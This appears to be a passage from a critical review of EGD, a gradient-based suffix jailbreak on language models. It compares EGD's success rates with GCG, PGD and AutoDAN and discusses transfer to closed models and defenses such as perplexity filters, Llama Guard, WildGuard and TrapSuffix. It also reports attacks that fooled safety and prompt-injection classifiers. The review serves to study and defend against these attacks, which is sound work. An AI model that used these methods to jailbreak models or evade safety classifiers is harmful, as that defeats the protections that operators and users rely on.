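Biswas and colleagues published their run times only in a logarithmic chart without numerical values, in which EGD is the fastest of the four attacks. One would expect a large gap between EGD and GCG. Geisler and colleagues measured 28.2 iterations per second for PGD and 0.3 for GCG on an A100 graphics card, a 94-fold difference. They used 256 candidates for GCG, and counting forward passes with that setting gives a ratio of about 65. The measured ratio is higher, but PGD attacked 25 prompts in parallel and the reported speed is an average over them. Mazeika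 and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100 to produce a single GCG suffix.

This speed advantage comes from skipping the candidate tests, and PGD skips them too. EGD removes the projection from PGD. Geisler and colleagues also timed GBDA, which needs no projection, at 29.3 iterations per second, and PGD was only about 4 percent slower with both of its projections. So dropping the projection can save a few percent at most, and any larger gap between EGD and PGD in the run-time chart probably comes from the code. The code may also explain the gap between EGD and SoftPromptThreats, which converts its vectors to tokens only once, at the end, and should therefore need slightly less compute per epoch than EGD.

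### How strong the PGD baseline was

PGD did far better in its original tests than in the EGD experiments, where its success rate on Vicuna 1.5 was 29.5 percent. Geisler and colleagues reported a success rate of 87 percent on Vicuna 1.3 after 60 seconds per prompt, compared with 83 percent for GCG and 40 percent for GBDA.

Much of the difference probably comes from how each team defined success. Geisler and colleagues used a string-matching test, which checks the reply only for stock refusal phrases, so a useless reply can pass if it avoids them. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length of the generated reply could change success rates on such tests by up to 30 percent. GCG's 83 percent also suggests a lenient test or an easy model, because at 0.3 iterations per second GCG had time for only about 18 steps.

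The original PGD implementation also completed more iterations, about 1,700 per prompt in 60 seconds, compared with probably 250 in the EGD experiments. PGD may need the extra iterations because its discrete suffix can go many iterations without improving.

Tuning may also have affected the results. Geisler and colleagues chose their PGD configuration after trying 128 random ones on 50 of their 100 test prompts. Biswas and colleagues list a step size for their version of PGD that falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 during the run, but no settings for the entropy projection. They chose a learning rate of 0.1 for EGD because it worked best "in most cases", and they don't mention a separate set of requests for tuning. If they compared learning rates on the test requests, EGD had a small advantage unrelated to its update rule. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of HarmBench's 510 behaviors for tuning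 to prevent this.

Chacko and colleagues used the same PGD implementation and write that its results are consistent with the original ones. The published success rates are not enough to confirm or refute this, because the tests and run lengths differed. EGD clearly beat this version of PGD under these settings, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of multiplying instead of projecting.

### GCG's results elsewhere

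GCG's published success rates vary even more. The table compares its success rates in the EGD paper, at the threshold of 5, with those in other studies that used requests from the same collections, all as percentages. The other studies are by Zou and colleagues for AdvBench, Mazeika and colleagues for HarmBench, and Menon and Cheng for JailbreakBench.

| Requests | Model | GCG in the other study | GCG in the EGD paper |
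|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama 2 | 56 | 12 |
| AdvBench | Vicuna | 99 | 34 |
| HarmBench | Llama 2 | 32.1 | 18 |
| HarmBench | Vicuna | 89.9 | 14 |
| HarmBench | Mistral | 85.5 | 36 |
| JailbreakBench | Vicuna | 54 | 24 |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral | 46 | 50 |

For the AdvBench figures, Zou and colleagues attacked the first 100 requests. They counted any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out the request as a success, with human judgment in doubtful cases. The HarmBench figures cover the test portion of its standard requests, which need no accompanying text or image. The Mistral model there is apparently the older v0.2.

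Menon and Cheng's experiment is the closest match to the EGD paper's. They used the same versions of Vicuna and Mistral as Biswas and colleagues, 250 iterations and all 100 JailbreakBench requests, with Google's Gemma 4 as the judge. Their result for Mistral is about the same as in the EGD paper, but the one for Vicuna is more than twice as high. A more lenient judge alone would probably have raised both, so the difference might come from the chat format or another detail of the setup. If so, that detail could have lowered every attack's score on Vicuna in the EGD paper, including EGD's own.

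GCG's rate on Llama 2 thus ranges from 12 to 56 percent. EGD's 20.5 percent falls within that range, so comparing it with a GCG figure from another paper would mean little. The comparison within the EGD paper is fairer because it used the same judges and requests for all four attacks.

### Two stronger attacks left out

Chacko and colleagues had tested two further attacks with the same judges, apparently on the same requests, and the EGD paper compares EGD with neither. One is their own regularized relaxation, the embedding attack with a distance penalty. The other is AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves jailbreak prompts. Their success rates at the threshold of 5, in percent, are:

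| Model | EGD | Regularized relaxation | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5 | 38.0 | 25.5 |
| Vicuna | 31.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| Mistral | 60.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Falcon | 50.5 | 54.5 | 43.0 |
| MPT | 45.5 | 52.0 | 46.5 |
| Successes out of 1,000 | 416 | 549 | 461 |

Regularized relaxation beat EGD on all five models and AutoDAN beat it on four, although some of the margins are small. Part of regularized relaxation's advantage may come from tuning, since Chacko and colleagues chose a learning rate for each model, from 0.1 for Llama 2 and Vicuna to 0.8 for MPT. At the threshold of 10, EGD slightly beat regularized relaxation on Falcon, 47.0 to 45.5 percent. Even so, three of the four EGD authors had already published a stronger attack, also continuous, when they described EGD as outperforming the state of the art. The EGD results support the narrower claim that EGD did better than the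 three attacks in the paper's own table.

### The missing control

Some models answer harmful requests without any attack, so measuring how much a suffix adds requires sending the same requests without it. Neither EGD paper reports this test, which would have needed only one reply per request and no optimization. Zou and colleagues included such a control when they tried GCG's suffixes on closed models. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8 percent of the requests and GPT-4 with 8 percent.

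Mazeika and colleagues measured compliance with plain requests, without any attack, for three of the five model families. On HarmBench's standard test requests, the compliance rate was 0 percent for Llama 2, 20.1 percent for Vicuna and 44.7 percent for Mistral. On the 50 HarmBench requests in the EGD paper, EGD's success rate was 20 percent on both Llama 2 and Vicuna and 50 percent on Mistral. EGD's rates for Vicuna and Mistral are therefore close to the rates Mazeika and colleagues found without an attack.

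One cannot simply subtract one set of numbers from the other, because the judges differ. The EGD paper's stricter test would probably have lowered the rates for plain requests too. That test may also explain why GCG's 14 percent on Vicuna is lower than the rate Mazeika and colleagues found without a suffix, or it may be that some suffixes confuse the model and make a harmful answer less likely.

SoftPromptThreats is the closest thing to a control in the EGD paper, because replacing its vectors with the nearest tokens probably undoes much of the optimization. It still succeeded on 30 percent of requests on Mistral, half of EGD's rate, and 19 percent on Vicuna, 60 percent of EGD's rate. If its suffixes did little, many of EGD's successes on these two models may not have needed an attack either. HarmBench has no results for Falcon or MPT to compare.

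The evidence that EGD's suffixes work is best for Llama 2. The model refused every standard request in HarmBench's test portion when no suffix was added, so the suffix probably caused most of EGD's 41 successes out of 200 on that model.

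## Later tests: equal compute, other models and defenses

The experiments so far required a separate search for each request and access to the target model's weights. Reusing suffixes across requests would take less compute, and reusing them across models could extend the attack to models whose weights are private. Biswas and colleagues tested both in their August 2025 preprint.

### Shared and transferred suffixes

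For each model and each collection, they optimized a single suffix on all 50 requests at once and scored it on the same 50 requests. They also took suffixes optimized on Llama 2 or Vicuna and tried them unchanged on the other models and on GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. The table shows the success rates in percent, next to those for a separate suffix per request:

| Target model | Separate suffixes | Shared suffix | Suffixes from Llama 2 | Suffixes from Vicuna |
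|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5 | 12.5 | – | 16.5 |
| Vicuna | 31.5 | 37.5 | 23.0 | – |
| Mistral | 60.0 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Falcon | 50.5 | 25.5 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| MPT | 45.5 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 21.0 | 20.0 |

Over all five open models, the shared suffixes succeeded 315 times out of 1,000 and the separate ones 416 times. Biswas and colleagues call the two comparable, which is fair for Vicuna and roughly fair for Mistral, but on Falcon the success rate fell by half with shared suffixes.

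On the JailbreakBench requests, one shared suffix succeeded against Vicuna 30 times out of 50, while 50 separately optimized suffixes succeeded only 15 times. This is odd, because any of the separate searches could in principle have found the shared suffix. Many of them therefore missed a string that works. They may have got stuck, or they may have found suffixes that have a lower target loss but are worse jailbreaks.

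Each epoch of the search for a shared suffix also uses about as much compute as one epoch in each of 50 separate searches, because it computes gradients for all 50 requests. The attacker gains only if the suffix also works on new requests, and Biswas and colleagues did not try any. AdvBench alone has 500 requests, which left 450 for such a test.

Testing the suffix on held-out requests, which were not used to optimize it, would show whether it works in general or only on those 50. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran such a test on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, and included the no-suffix control that the EGD papers lack. They optimized each suffix on either one or ten requests, appended it to 100 held-out requests and averaged a judge model's scores.

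Twenty exclamation marks in place of the suffix scored 2 percent, so this model rarely complied without help. The same exclamation marks inside a jailbreak template handwritten by other researchers scored 72 percent. Optimizing a suffix inside the template added at most about 6 points when the search used a single request. Without the exclamation-mark control, it would have been easy to credit the optimizer with success that came mostly from the template.

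The transferred EGD suffixes need the same control. On Mistral, Falcon and MPT, suffixes optimized on another model came within 5 percentage points of the success rate of shared suffixes optimized on the target itself. The suffixes may exploit something these models have in common, or the models may comply with many of the requests regardless of the suffix. On the HarmBench requests, suffixes transferred to Mistral succeeded 42 percent of the time when they came from Llama 2 and 36 percent when they came from Vicuna. Mazeika and colleagues had measured a 44.7 percent success rate on Mistral with no suffix, though they used a different judge and apparently an older version of the model.

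The evidence for real transfer is stronger on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 refused every plain request in the HarmBench test, but suffixes from Vicuna succeeded 16.5 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 complied with only 1.8 percent of plain requests in the original GCG experiments, although those experiments used different requests and judging.

Biswas and colleagues do not say whether they transferred separate or shared suffixes. They also tried GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Anthropic's Claude and report "limited success" without giving figures.

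### Benchmarks with a fixed compute budget

Two benchmarks from 2026 give every attack the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) instead of the same number of epochs, so PGD gets far more steps than GCG.

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 attacks, including EGD, and allows $10^{17}$ FLOPs per run. The task is to find a suffix that makes the model produce a string of random tokens. Averaged over five models, the final loss was 4.44 for PGD and 4.43 for GCG. PGD did better on Llama 2 (3.54 against 4.15) and GCG on Gemma 7B (5.04 against 6.04), but the standard deviations are larger than either gap. If the loss is an average per token, as its size suggests, 4.4 means a probability of about 1 percent for each required token, so neither attack usually came close to forcing the whole string.

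The paper's November 2026 version gives no results for EGD, so PGD is the nearest substitute. PGD clearly trailed GCG at equal epochs in the EGD paper, but here the two are level at equal compute, although the task is also different. An EGD step takes about as much compute as a PGD step, so a compute limit should help EGD similarly. Low compute per step is not enough on its own, though, because two other continuous attacks, GBDA and PEZ, did badly, averaging 11.0 and 11.2.

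Because the target tokens are random, the benchmark tests almost only how well an attack searches. The model has no particular reason to refuse to print them, and no harmful reply follows when it prints them. Panfilov and colleagues also removed features that help specifically with jailbreaking. For example, PGD normally gives the first token of the target five times the weight of the others, because a model that starts with a word like "Sure" is much less likely to refuse, but the benchmark weights all tokens equally. Panfilov and colleagues warn that an attack that does poorly on this task may still be a good jailbreak.

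Chacko and colleagues' regularized relaxation illustrates the warning. It had beaten EGD at jailbreaking all five models, but it finished second to last among the untuned attacks in the table, with an average loss of 16.5. The change of task may explain this, or the default settings may have suited the attack badly, since Chacko and colleagues had tuned its learning rate for each model.

When Panfilov and colleagues tuned GCG's settings over 100 trials, its average loss fell from 4.43 to 3.26, a much larger change than the gap between GCG and PGD. They caution that comparing a new attack with untuned baselines can overstate its contribution. The EGD paper made this kind of comparison, using GCG's original candidate settings.

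Ben-Tov and Sharif chose a task closer to jailbreaking. They tested 14 optimizers on getting a model to begin an affirmative reply to a harmful request, as in the EGD experiments, but used four newer models: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. They ran each optimizer 45 times per model (15 requests with three random seeds each) and limited each run to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, roughly the compute used by one full GCG run. For each request and seed, they ranked the optimizers by the lowest loss reached.

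Two GCG variants, PAL and MAC, had the best mean ranks, about 3 and 3.5, compared with about 4.5 for GCG. Only PAL's lead over GCG is statistically significant. GBDA and PEZ again trailed the GCG variants. The benchmark includes neither PGD nor EGD, so its poor results for continuous attacks apply only to GBDA and PEZ, which are older methods.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also had a judge model score how harmful the replies were. Optimizers that reached a lower loss tended to produce more harmful replies (a rank correlation of 0.90), which supports using the loss to tell good optimizers from bad ones. But the optimizers differed enormously in strength, so the correlation does not show that a slightly lower loss leads to more jailbreaks.

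A single run of the published EGD attack, probably 250 epochs, would use only about 0.4 percent of this benchmark's budget, so it would not be a fair entry. Using the full budget would require about 250 restarts or a far longer search, and Biswas and colleagues report neither.

### Private weights

Against a service that keeps its weights private, EGD depends on suffixes that transfer from an open model. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of transfer using a different suffix attack, one designed to transfer. Suffixes from Llama 3 8B succeeded on 20 percent of requests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11 percent on GPT-4.1 Mini. Suffixes from Vicuna 13B succeeded on only 1 to 3 percent. All three targets are several generations old by late 2026, and the comparison did not include a control without a suffix.

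Keeping weights private cannot protect open models, because their weights are already public. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware also chooses which filters to run with it, so filters and classifiers mainly protect hosted services.

### Perplexity filters

Du and colleagues compared a range of defenses on three open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B), using the 100 JailbreakBench requests and five suffix attacks. None of the five is a continuous relaxation, so GCG has to stand in for EGD. The table gives the success rates for GCG and AutoDAN, averaged over the three models, and for all five attacks together:

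| Defense | GCG (%) | AutoDAN (%) | All five attacks (%) | Added delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 46 | 53 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 5 | 46 | 36 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard, reading the request | 12 | 31 | 26 | 0.38 |
| Llama Guard, reading the reply | 15 | 27 | 25 | 0.41 |
| WildGuard, reading the request | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.30 |
| WildGuard, reading the reply | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.23 |
| TrapSuffix (excluding traced jailbreaks) | 2 | 0 | 1 | about 0 |

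A perplexity filter runs a language model over the incoming text and rejects text that the model finds too improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is low for ordinary sentences and high for strings of unrelated tokens. EGD's suffixes would probably score high, because nothing in its loss or regularizers rewards natural text. Biswas and colleagues leave evading perplexity filters to future work.

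The filter in the comparison reduced GCG's success rate from 35 to 5 percent but had no effect on AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts. The method's main limit is that it measures how natural a text looks, not what is being requested. An attack whose search also rewards fluency may get past the filter, though this requirement leaves fewer suffixes to choose from. Setting the threshold also involves a trade-off, because harmless text containing code or unusual names can look improbable too. The comparison covers only attacks, so it does not show how many harmless requests each defense would block.

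### Input and output classifiers

A separate classifier can screen the request before the chat model answers, or the reply before the user sees it. One such classifier, Meta's Llama Guard, roughly halved the average success rate. Another, WildGuard, brought it close to zero but added over two seconds to each request and used about 29 gigabytes of additional memory.

These tests were easy for the classifiers in one respect, because the attacks had optimized their suffixes against the chat model alone and left the harmful request in plain words before the suffix. A classifier applied to the reply has a further advantage, because a successful jailbreak has to produce harmful content there, whatever the suffix looks like.

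But classifiers are also neural networks, and an attacker with their weights can search for text that misleads them. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta model that detects prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that another model will process). They used GCG to optimize one string on 50 injections. When they added it to 1,953 others, the classifier labelled the vast majority as harmless. Panfilov and colleagues tested attacks on a larger safety classifier, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The strongest attack succeeded up to 80 percent of the time, while previously published ones stayed below 50 percent.

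Both classifiers have public weights, but a service can keep its own classifier private, which would force the attacker to rely on transfer here as well. The same text would also have to mislead the classifier and make the chat model comply, which is harder than doing either alone. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured only the classifier's verdict, not whether the altered injections still worked.

### Training that hinders the search

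Developers can also train the chat model itself to misdirect suffix searches. TrapSuffix, the defense that Du and colleagues propose, fine-tunes a small add-on to the weights using 100 "trap" suffixes that are rare in ordinary text. The training lowers the target loss of suffixes containing a trap relative to similar suffixes without one, and it steers the gradient towards traps as replacements. Another term in the training objective keeps the loss of trap suffixes high enough that the model should not comply. The model also learns to answer them with harmless text that contains no refusal, so attacks that stop as soon as the refusals disappear will stop before they succeed. A search should then either settle on a useless suffix or return one that contains a recognizable trap.

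The abstract of Du and colleagues' paper gives an average success rate "below 0.01%", but the results table gives it as the fraction 0.01, or 1 percent. That figure also counts a successful jailbreak as defended if its suffix contains a trap. Du and colleagues recorded 124 successful jailbreaks, 109 of them traceable in this way. If these come from the same 1,500 attempts as the table, as seems likely from the numbers, the model complied about 8 percent of the time. For the attack designed to transfer, the rate was about 30 percent.

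Tracing helps only if the operator acts on it, and it can produce false alarms. Du and colleagues suggest setting the detection threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary text, which could flag up to a fifth of harmless prompts. The training also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.7 and 4.2 percentage points.

They also tested attackers who know about the defense, but only with GCG on Qwen 2.5 7B. GCG never succeeded, even when it avoided every trap or ran for 4,000 iterations. The trap-avoidance test used only 25 requests, so its result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11 percent. Without any defense, GCG had succeeded on only 28 percent of requests on this model, so the true benefit could be much smaller than a drop from 28 percent to zero. It is also unclear how far the results apply to EGD, because the training shapes gradients at suffixes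 made of real tokens, while EGD computes gradients at blends of tokens.

Research on image classifiers shows how a defense of this kind can fail. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers by rewarding correct guesses, which made the gradients smaller and less stable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one network's accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 5 to 56 percent. But images altered using conventionally trained networks still fooled the new ones, because the training had made the weak spots harder to find with gradients without removing them.

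TrapSuffix did well on the corresponding checks, transfer from an undefended model and search without gradients. Suffixes optimized on the original models had a success rate of zero on the defended ones. The success rate of JSAA, which changes suffixes at random and needs no gradient, fell from 85 percent to about 5 percent, including traced jailbreaks. But Du and colleagues did not test either method with an attacker who knew about the traps.
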